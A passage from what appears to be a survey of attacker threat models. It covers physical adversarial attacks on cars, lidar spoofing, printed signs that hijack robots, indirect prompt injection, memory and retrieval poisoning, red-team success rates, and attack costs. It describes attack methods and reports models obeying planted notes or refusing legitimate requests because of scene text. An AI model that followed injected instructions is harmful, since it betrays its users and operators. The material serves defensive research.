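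When Wang and colleagues recalculated some earlier results on this basis, attack success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by the usual measure fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model's weights. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the vulnerable car remembered stop signs. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own undisclosed models probably account for much of the rest.

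### Attacking the sensor

An attacker can interfere with the sensor instead of altering the object, for example by putting a dotted sticker on the camera's lens, as in *Adversarial camera stickers*. The sticker affects whatever the camera sees, but someone has to get to the camera to attach it.

Light can have a similar effect from farther away. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a small spinning fan of infrared lamps on a traffic sign. People can't see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it as a red or purple shape. The attacker has to be there only to mount the device, and can later switch it on for a chosen car. The full pattern appears only if the camera's exposure lasts at least one rotation. At 30 rotations a second, that takes 1/30 of a second, so Kühr and colleagues limit the attack to dawn and night. They tested it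 on 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres and report high success rates.

Lidar, which many self-driving cars use, measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes how an attacker can send false pulses without touching the sensor or its data. An echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes a point seem 15 metres farther away. The 2024 survey *Navigating Threats* describes such attackers by the number of false points they can inject, how well they control the points' distance, pattern and shape, and whether they can hit a moving vehicle.

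Moving vehicles were long the main obstacle to physical attacks on lidar. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), which uses electromagnetic interference to hide objects, succeeded in 167 of 200 attempts on a moving car, but only within 4 metres and below 10 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025) built equipment that automatically tracks a car and aims at its lidar, and used it to attack a car moving at 60 km/h. Cheaper equipment can also work, as in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which used mirrors, though only at low speed in clear, dry weather. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), false lidar signals shifted a vehicle's estimate of its own position by 4.2 metres or more, which exceeds the width of a typical lane.

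### Signs that a robot can read

Some robots and experimental vehicles now use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, to decide what to do next. Words in the scene can then act as instructions, much as hidden text in a web page can. The attacker doesn't need a precise pattern of colours, because a printed word is still readable from many angles.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested a physical attack on a small robotic car that should have stopped for an obstacle. A printed sign on the obstacle telling the car to go ahead worked in 87.8% of trials when GPT-4o made the decisions and 54.3% with InternVL, a smaller open model. With the sign beside the obstacle, the figures were 92.5% and 42.1%. Without any sign, the two models wrongly chose to go ahead 4.3% and 17.4% of the time. In one case GPT-4o's output included a warning that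 the car might crash but still told it to proceed. The attacker knows the system prompt and can query the model beforehand, but doesn't need its weights.

An attacker who puts words on a sign still has to allow for changing views. In a simulated drone landing, Burbano and colleagues' signs designed for a single image worked 84% of the time on that image and 48% on new ones. Signs designed for many images worked 73% of the time on those images and 71% on new ones. Colour also mattered. Signs with well-chosen words worked 25.5% of the time in plain black and white and 72.75% when the colours were chosen too, while good colours with poorly chosen words worked only 6.3% of the time.

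Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) also found that wording mattered most, in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They left paper notes on a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, photographed the table from above, and asked three models for a plan. The notes worked in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while those worded as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked in 57% to 80% of trials on the first two models, depending on the command. Rearranging the table made little difference. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note, so the model had read it and deferred to it. The study tested only the plans, and the arm never moved.

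Covering all text in the image before the model saw it reduced attack success to zero. That works for a robot sorting fruit, but not for one that has to read medicine labels. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a robot arm guided by GPT-4o, which ignored a genuine handwritten warning about wet paint and, in another test, refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork. Burbano and colleagues add that a vehicle in the street can't take instructions only from known speakers, since it may need to obey a road worker holding up a sign.

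An attacker who uses readable text doesn't need exact values, and usually doesn't need the model's weights. The attacker still has to get the sign into view at the right moment, large enough to read, and bystanders can read it too. Burbano and colleagues made the attack work with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which would be less obvious in some places. The method doesn't work against a system that only sorts signs into fixed categories. The tested models all date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

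### Describing physical access

The term "physical access" covers attackers with very different requirements. A threat model could distinguish them by stating the attacker's distance from the target, time spent near it, equipment and number of tries.

| Attack | Tested distance | Time near the target | Equipment | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames (Sharif and colleagues) | Fixed, indoors | The whole attempt | Inkjet printer | Each photograph the camera takes |
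| Stop-sign stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | 1.5 to 12 m in fixed positions | Long enough to attach them | Printer | Every passing car, until somebody removes them |
| Infrared display (Kühr and colleagues) | Up to 20 m | Long enough to mount it | Home-built lamp fan | Chosen cars, at dawn or night |
| Electromagnetic interference (*PhantomLiDAR*) | Up to 4 m | The whole attack | Antenna aimed at the car | While the attacker stays close |
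| Paper note (Samarakoon and colleagues) | Table under a camera | Long enough to leave it | Printer | Every task, until somebody removes it |

The time a physical attack has to work depends on the car's speed as well as the attack's range. A pattern that works within 20 metres of the camera has about nine seconds to act on a car moving at 5 mph, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, but only 1.2 seconds at 60 km/h. The shorter time may help an attacker who wants to hide a sign, because the camera captures fewer images of it, but it makes an attack that requires aiming a laser harder.

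The number of tries an attacker gets depends on whom they want to hit. If the attack works on only one model of car, an attacker who is after a particular driver may have no chance, because repeating the attack on a different model achieves nothing. An attacker who leaves a sticker on a public stop sign and doesn't care which car misses it has a much better chance. If one in 20 passing cars were the vulnerable model, the chance that at least one of the next 100 cars was vulnerable would be over 99%.

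## What can an attacker do who controls only part of the context window?

An attacker can add text to a model's context window through a printed sign, web page, email or file that the model reads. Other people write the rest of the context.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and named it indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that fetches web pages or reads email puts strangers' text next to its user's request. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sidebar could read the page open in the browser and follow instructions on it that the user couldn't see.

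### Who writes the window

| Part of the window | Who normally writes it | How an outsider can get text into it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer instructions | The developer | Usually can't |
| User request | The user | By getting the user to paste copied text |
| Conversation history | The user and the model | Through earlier replies that the attack influenced |
| Memory | The application, from earlier sessions | By getting the application to save the planted text |
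| Tool results | Websites, email senders, authors of files | By writing a page, an email or a comment |
| Retrieved documents | Contributors to the collection | By adding or editing documents |

NIST calls the last two rows resource control. The simplest measure is the attacker's share of the window. Suppose an assistant reads 20 emails of 300 tokens each to find the urgent ones. The developer's instructions take up 2,000 tokens, the request 50, the earlier conversation 1,500 and memory 300. A stranger who sent one of the emails wrote 300 of the 9,850 tokens, or about 3%.

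That share doesn't measure how much the email can do. A threat model also needs to specify where the text appears, when the attacker has to write it, what the attacker knows about the request, whether the text persists, and how likely the model is to read it.

The position of the attacker's text can affect whether the attack succeeds. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested an agent that calls several tools in turn, planting the same kind of instruction in the result of a different call each time. With GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials at the first call, four at the second, two at the third, and none at the fourth or fifth. The study treats only the first three calls as part of the agent's sequence, so the zeros may partly mean that the agent had finished before it reached the text. Zero successes in 20 trials is also compatible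 with a true success rate of up to 16%.

An indirect attacker usually has to write the injected text before the user makes a request, and never sees the model's answer. Greshake and colleagues describe a way to loosen the first limit. A short planted instruction can make the model fetch a longer one from the attacker's server, where the attacker can keep changing it.

Experiments often give the attacker more knowledge than a stranger would have. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which participants controlled a fixed part of one email, file or web page. Participants could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

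An attacker's instruction normally stops having an effect when the session ends. Greshake and colleagues warned that the attacker could make it last by having the model copy it into memory, an attack now known as memory poisoning. Some ChatGPT plugins could already save whole conversations, including the retrieved documents. Suppose a planted note has a 1% chance of working each time the model reads it. If 100 later sessions load the note and the sessions are independent, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, compared with 1% for the same note in an email that the model reads once. If applications share a memory, the note can also reach a model that never read the email.

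### Being retrieved and being followed

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called a retriever turns the question and every text in a collection into lists of numbers, picks the k texts most similar to the question, and adds them to the context window. An attacker who plants texts in the collection succeeds with probability

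P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(followed | retrieved).

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker who plants texts in the document collection a chatbot searches. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, but can't read the collection or query the chatbot's model. In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker doesn't know the retriever either. Each planted text begins with the question itself, because the retriever looks for texts that resemble the question and no text resembles it more closely. The rest is a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that presents the false answer as fact.

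Zou and colleagues planted five such texts per question, and the chatbot retrieved five texts per question. They compared the result with texts that satisfied only one of the two conditions. These are the figures for Natural Questions, a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia:

| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
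| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question, then the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The question alone always reached the model but gave it no reason to answer wrongly. The false passage alone often persuaded the model, but on average it filled only 48% of the five places. That average isn't the P(retrieved) of the formula, because a question can go wrong when only two or three of its five retrieved texts come from the attacker.

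The full attack also succeeded on two larger collections, 99% of the time with 5,233,329 texts and 91% with 8,841,823. All three figures are for Google's PaLM 2. The rates for GPT-4 and six other models of that generation were similar, between 88% and 98%. Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions per collection and counted a success whenever the false answer appeared in the reply. Checking replies by hand gave rates close to the automatic ones.

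### A tiny share of the collection, nearly all of the evidence

The five planted texts were about 0.0002% of the 2,681,468 texts in the collection but 96% of what the retriever passed to the model. The retriever keeps only the closest matches, so clean texts on other subjects don't compete with the planted ones. When Zou and colleagues repeated the test on 21,015,324 Wikipedia texts, nearly eight times as many, the success rate on the same questions fell from 97% to 95%.

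A poison rate for the collection therefore gives almost no information about this attack. The relevant quantities are N, the number of planted texts per question, and k, the number of texts the system retrieves. With N at 5, the planted texts can fill every place when k is 5, but at most a quarter of the places when k is 20. Success fell as k rose above 5 because the extra texts were all clean. An attacker can respond by planting more, and 20 texts would still be less than 0.001% of the collection.

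Planting those texts takes far fewer edits than poisoning pretraining data. Carlini and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of well-timed edits end up in a stored copy of Wikipedia. At that rate, an attacker would need about 77 edits to plant five poisoned articles, compared with about 3,850 to plant the 250 documents needed for a pretraining backdoor. But the 77 edits would change the answer to only one question in one application, and the effect ends when the operator refreshes the copy.

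Harder conditions lower the headline figure without bringing it near zero:

| Condition | Success rate on the three collections |
|---|---|
| Basic system, five planted texts, five retrieved | 97%, 99%, 91% |
| User asks the question in different words | 87%, 93%, 79% |
| Systems that check the quality of what they retrieve or reflect on their own answers | 73% to 87% |
| Agent that searches step by step before answering | 72%, 58%, 52% |

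The second row shows that knowing the exact wording gains the attacker about 6 to 12 percentage points. Without it, the attacker still knew what the user would ask about. Two filters did little to stop the attack. Removing duplicate texts changed nothing because GPT-4 wrote a different passage each time, and flagging texts with high perplexity also flagged many clean ones.

A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), allows the attacker only one planted text per question and reports better results than existing attacks. This attacker is much weaker, because when the system retrieves five texts (k = 5), the other four may all contradict the planted one.

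Zou and colleagues' retrievers rank texts only by similarity to the question. A web search engine usually weighs a site's reputation too, so a new page that repeats a popular question would probably rank far below established ones. Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to use search engine optimisation to raise their pages' rankings. This takes the least effort on topics with few good pages, such as those on which chatbots cited Pravda sites.

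### Instructions already on the web

Planted instructions already appear on thousands of web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, for 3,963 phrases typical of these attacks. After discarding tutorials and news reports about such attacks, they were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other search services raised the total to 15,387 injections. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out that the search finds only the phrases it looks for. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because it can miss disguised or non-English text.

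Site operators themselves wrote 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl, often to protect their content or to identify AI crawlers. Third parties, such as people posting job advertisements, wrote 17.6%. Users wrote only 1.8%, on 127 pages, in places such as comments and forums. The most common type is an instruction to return random numbers, which spoils a crawler's data and has little other effect.

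Many of these injections may never reach a model. More than half of the operators' own injections were in HTTP headers, the information that a server sends with a page, so an agent that reads only the page doesn't see them. About 70% of all the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised such pages. When the models received plain text, up to 8% of trials succeeded, and smaller models did worst. When the page kept its structure, 0.2% to 1.1% succeeded. The developer's choice of how to convert a page therefore affects both factors of the formula.

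Google also searched Common Crawl and found mostly pranks and experiments, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Some pages contained instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine, though Google thought these were unlikely to work as written. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated coordinated campaign.

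At least one use of indirect prompt injection has a clear commercial motive. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that the research group Unit 42 documented 22 techniques in March 2026, along with what the group called the first observed attempt to use such an attack to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. That attacker writes the whole advertisement and knows the model's task in advance, advantages that few other indirect attackers have.

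### One attempt or two hundred

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. To succeed, participants usually had to conceal the attack as well. In one scenario, a marketing email got the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

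A rate per attempt and a share of scenarios can diverge widely. Suppose two models each face 40 scenarios. The first fails 1% of the time in every scenario. The second fails 40% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 39. Both have an average rate of 1% per attempt. If pᵢ is the chance that one attempt works in scenario i, and attempts are independent, the share of m scenarios that fall within k attempts is

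(1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

For k = 200, this is 87% for the first model and 2.5% for the second. A rate should be published with the number of attempts, and preferably also the number of scenarios broken.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives several such figures. Some come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from successful attacks in its competitions. Others come from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran on newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. The probes in the table are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The oldest figures, for Claude Opus 4.6, come from VentureBeat.

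| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, best model from another company | Not given | 9.2% within 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Shade, no probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Shade, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
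| Claude Opus 5, Shade, no probes | 2.68% | 27 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% within 200 |

Most other companies' models failed between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts on the benchmark. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 had low failure rates in OpenAI's own tests against attacks typed directly into the chat and higher ones against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

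The two tests rank the Claude models differently on safety. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the benchmark but worse against Shade, while Shade succeeded in only 7 of 40 scenarios against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. A fixed collection of attacks also goes out of date. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September figure for the same model is 4.8%, probably because the newer version of the benchmark added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security.

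For an indirect attacker, an attempt can mean a victim's agent reading the injected text once. Sending the same email to a thousand inboxes then gives a thousand attempts, and if each has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

The other kind is rehearsal, in which the attacker tests and revises the planted text on their own copy of the agent as many times as they like. *IterInject* (2026) measured the benefit on four open models by revising each planted text based on the agent's response. Unrevised texts worked in 19 of 992 cases and revised ones in 635. The unrevised baseline may not be the same as the first attempt, though. For one model, successes reportedly took 1.62 attempts on average, but the average would be about 2 or more if nearly all of them had needed a second attempt.

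Rehearsal matters because a text that has worked once often works again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had broken, at least half succeeded. An attacker whose texts succeed 0.5% of the time might need about 200 rehearsals on average to find one that works, but that text would then work about half the time. Real attackers are worse off if they don't know how the victim has set up the agent or if the provider notices the rehearsals.

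### Train the model or limit the agent

Developers disagree about how far training can solve the problem. If a model learned to treat everything in a web page or email as information and never as instructions, indirect injection would fail wherever the text appeared. There is evidence that training helps. Dziemian and colleagues found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. VentureBeat reports that without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 50.7% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% with the later Opus 4.8.

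Opus 5 had a 0% attack success rate in 129 browser scenarios. But safeguards around the model had already cut Opus 4.8's rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, so the 0% can't be credited to training alone. In its September card, Anthropic also reports that attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused in a browser test still succeed on newer models without the additional safeguards.

OpenAI has been less hopeful, and in December 2025 it described the threat to its browser agent as persistent and unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). It favours limiting what a deceived agent can do. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-support worker, who may believe a lie but can't pay out more than the refund system allows. OpenAI's equivalent of that limit, Safe Url, is triggered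 when an agent is about to send conversation data to a third party. The user sees exactly what would be sent and has to confirm, or the system blocks it.

A fixed limit applies equally to an attacker's first attempt and the two-hundredth, whereas a defence that only lowers the success rate is more likely to fail as attempts add up. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, argue more generally that defences designed for systems that only answer don't carry over cleanly to systems that act. Dziemian and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also call for designs that restrict an agent's powers and keep untrusted text from steering it. One of their reasons is that a single attack template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that many models share a weakness.

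In practice, the companies combine the two. OpenAI's December update paired a newly trained model with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic uses both probes that inspect incoming text and a classifier that can block dangerous actions. The disagreement is about what an operator may allow an agent to do until the remaining failures are rare enough. Even if failures are rare, an agent that reads thousands of outside texts a day will encounter some.

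Limits on actions work best when the harmful action looks different from the useful ones. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's task. An assistant that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, so a rule can't forbid that, and asking the user to confirm every message would defeat the assistant's purpose.

Neither approach does much against Zou and colleagues' attack. The planted passages contain a false statement rather than instructions, so a model that ignored every instruction in its data could still base its answer on them. The harm is the false answer itself, and answering questions is what the system is supposed to do. An operator can make the attack harder by controlling who may add to the collection, or by retrieving more texts than an attacker is likely to have planted and checking whether independent sources agree.

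## Are the assumed capabilities realistic, and could cost replace abstract budgets?

An attack budget, such as a number of poisoned documents, queries or changed pixels, defines what an assumed attacker may do, but not whether anyone would make the effort. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that papers mostly study elaborate attacks, while real attackers manage with simple ones. The title refers to gradient-based methods such as projected gradient descent.

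Apruzzese and colleagues read the 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% considered only neural networks, 63% tested on images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on a real system. The papers also disagreed about basic terms. One paper's "white-box" attacker had the training data and another's didn't, while a third paper used "gray-box" for an attacker much like the second. In a February 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues added that only three of the papers gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

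Similar doubts appeared before and after that survey. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the usual measure of accuracy on altered test examples applies to deployed models, and noted that attackers can use other methods. Grosse and colleagues later compared the threat models of the six most studied attacks with how companies use AI.

### Simple tricks against real systems

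In Facebook's spam defences, the deep-learning classifier that researchers would typically attack comes last. Earlier layers check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and activity unlike that of normal users. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The automation layer alone blocks attacks that query the system repeatedly over a short time.

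Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in the records of a company that detects phishing pages from their appearance. In July 2022, its detector was unsure about 9,174 pages, and the researchers had to go through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that could have been adversarial examples. These pages had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, missing company names and busy backgrounds. Phishers have used such tricks for decades against software that reads text in images. The pages had little in common with adversarial examples made with gradient methods.

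This sample can't settle whether real attackers use gradients, though, because it includes only pages the detector was uncertain about. A page that fooled the detector completely would have been classified as harmless with high confidence and left out of the sample. A well-made gradient attack is designed to produce that result. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove that real attackers don't use gradients.

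Their last case, a contest held in 2021, suggests that a query count is a poor measure of effort. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each still looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams managed all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, and the contest ranked them in that order. But the 608 queries came from one person who finished on day 12. The two winners took all 42 days, and sent few queries because they had seen how few the leader was using.

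That is up to 84 person-days compared with 12. The winners spent up to 72 more person-days to save 288 queries, which outside a contest makes sense only if one query costs as much as a quarter of a day's work. The real gap was probably smaller, since the winners spent some of that time waiting for their rivals to move.

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to cover the whole system, not just one model inside it, and to include the costs to attacker and defender. A designer would weigh the attacker's likely gain against the cost of attacking, estimate the damage, and build a defence only if it costs less than the risk it removes. They suggest estimating labour from the time a team needs to write the attack code. They also ask companies to share outlines of their systems with researchers, and researchers to publish their code without fear of blame for mistakes.

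### Why assume a strong attacker anyway

The best argument for assuming a strong attacker is that a defence usually stays in use long enough to face attackers its designers did not have in mind. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that looked robust because they made gradient-based attacks fail. Its new attacks got past seven of the nine defences it studied. The paper concludes that a defence must also withstand attacks nobody has developed yet.

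*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in network intrusion detection, because an intruder can't see the detector's gradients and normally can't query it. This is reasonable if the detector stays private, but deployed models don't always. Google, for example, had published the weights of Magika, which Gmail uses.

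A gradient attack can also stand in for a slower attack that doesn't use gradients. Nasr and colleagues considered the objection that a real attacker would use fuzzing, which means trying many variations of a file. They assume that such an attacker would follow much the same search as theirs, but pick changes at random and keep the best. If so, a gradient attack lets a tester find quickly what the attacker might find slowly.

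Attacks also get cheaper once somebody has built the tools. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, is quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues as saying that the expensive part of a campaign of adversarial examples is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious marks in common, not the optimisation. He meant this as a reason to worry about other threats first. But somebody only has to build the tool once. A hypothetical $50,000 tool would add $500 to the cost of each attack if it were used for 100 attacks, and five cents if it were used for a million.

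A common budget also lets researchers compare attacks without agreeing on prices, as He and colleagues did by giving each attack the same number of calls to the target. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that research may properly assume attackers with perfect knowledge, but they argue that because testing costs money, a company will sensibly start with the common threats. The disagreement is therefore more about which attacks a defender should pay to stop first than about which are possible.

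### What to count instead

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spending on accounts, API calls and hardware | Labour, unless somebody puts a price on it |
| Expert time | Skill and effort | Differences between experts, and the value of a reusable tool |
| Computation | Work by all the models and searches in an attack | How visible the attack is, and the hidden work inside a closed model |
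| Calls to the target | Exposure to the provider | Work on the attacker's own machines |
| Risk of detection | Flags, bans and lost accounts | Attacks that the defender never notices |

A defender who has no prices can use scores instead. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) have the owner of a system fill in a questionnaire about one kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. The questions cover, for example, how easily that person could alter the model's inputs and how much harm a wrong output would do. The owner answers the questions about safety and impact on a scale from zero to one. The software combines the answers with a list of what each attack requires and with success rates from published studies, then ranks the attacks by risk.

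Shapira and colleagues tested the method on six applications and report that it agreed closely with experts. A ranking is enough for choosing what to fix first, but it doesn't show whether an attack would cost $60 or $60,000. The success rates come from the literature that Apruzzese and colleagues criticise, so the scores may reflect its generous assumptions.

### Charging for queries that get flagged

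A plain query budget treats all requests alike, but a filter for banned images doesn't. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that an accepted upload costs the sender almost nothing, while a flagged one can lead to a suspended account. They want attacks to minimise

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total and Q_flagged are the numbers of all queries and of flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. In their tests of five published attacks on an image classifier, at least half of each attack's queries were of the flagged kind.

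Some of those flags are avoidable. The attacks see only the label, so they must repeatedly find where it changes on the line between a harmless picture and the banned one. Suppose the line has 1,000 steps. Repeatedly halving the interval takes ten queries, about five of which land on the banned side and raise flags. Checking every step from the harmless end takes up to 1,000 queries but raises only one flag. Checking every 32nd step until one is flagged, then checking the single steps just before it, takes about 64 queries at most and raises two flags.

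The next table compares attacks that reach the same L2 distance on ImageNet. Among the older attacks, HopSkipJump needs the fewest queries and OPT the most. The stealthy versions use a line search instead of a binary search, and their totals are rough estimates based on the published multipliers. The last two columns give the total cost as a multiple of the cost of one flagged query.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Cost if a flag costs 1,000 ordinary queries | Cost if a flag costs 10,000 |
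|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 955 | 953 |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 4,985 | 4,976 |
| Stealthy OPT | About 1.7 million | 686 | About 2,360 | About 850 |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump | About 1.1 million | About 610 | About 1,750 | About 720 |

Stealthy OPT outperforms ordinary HopSkipJump only when a flagged query costs more than about 6,300 ordinary queries. Based on rules that Facebook and Twitter published in 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues guess that the true ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the best attack may differ from site to site.

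Attacks can sometimes be compared without knowing prices. For L∞ changes, a stealthy version of the RayS attack raised 1.77 times fewer flags than the original and sent 8% fewer ordinary queries, so it is cheaper whatever a flag costs.

The choice is less clear against a commercial detector of sexual images. The original RayS took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the stealthy version took 311, 79 of them flagged. The original is better under a query budget. But if the detector guarded a site with Meta's rule of a one-day restriction after seven violations, the original would use up 25 accounts and the stealthy version 12.

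*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects to the treatment of ordinary queries, since the stealthy attacks can send millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. The formula does include a cost for ordinary queries, c₀, but Debenedetti and colleagues often set it to zero in their experiments. Their cost also ignores defences that look for a series of similar queries, which would be likely to detect thousands of small steps along one line.

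### What one success costs

An attacker who can keep trying pays on average

C = c/p + d·L/p

for each success. Here c is the cost of one attempt, p its chance of success, d the chance that the attempt leads to detection, and L what the attacker then loses.

A cost estimate for planting comments in training data must use a success rate and a price for the same unit, such as a page tried or a comment placed. Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate of 0.13% is per page tried. An attacker whose software skips pages without comment sections has a higher rate, about 4% per comment placed.

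The table gives the cost of getting 250 comments into a corpus. Both prices per comment are assumptions, one cent for fully automated posting and ten cents for a paid service. The last column adds the assumptions that websites catch one comment in five and that each catch costs the attacker a 50-cent account.

| Assumed price | If the attacker pays for every page tried | If the attacker pays only for comments placed | Comments placed, plus losses from detection |
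|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | About $1,900 | About $63 | About $870 |
| $0.10 | About $19,000 | About $630 | About $1,600 |

Using the wrong rate overstates the cost about thirtyfold. At the lower price, each comment costs one cent to post and an average of ten cents in lost accounts, so detection adds more to the attacker's cost than posting does. A website therefore deters a cheap automated campaign more by catching more comments or making accounts more expensive than by slowing posting down.

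These sums also depend on what counts as a success. Matching the amount of text in the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would take about 8,400 surviving comments and cost about $2,100 or $21,000, before any losses from detection. For images, an attacker could once have controlled 0.01% of the web-scale dataset LAION-400M by buying expired domains for $60 a year.

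### A price for each perturbation budget

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* gives prices for attacks on commercial models. Its attack covers parts of a picture, queries the target model on the covered versions, and uses the answers to decide which regions to alter. This takes 121 queries per picture, which cost about $0.15 in API charges for GPT-5 and $0.21 for either Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the price per successful attack (the price per picture divided by the success rate) for three L∞ budgets, assuming 121 queries per picture at each budget.

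| Largest change to a colour value | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | $0.59 (26% succeed) | $1.88 (11%) | $21.30 (1%) |
| 8/255 | $0.19 (82%) | $0.45 (46%) | $4.26 (5%) |
| 16/255 | $0.16 (97%) | $0.24 (85%) | $0.30 (70%) |

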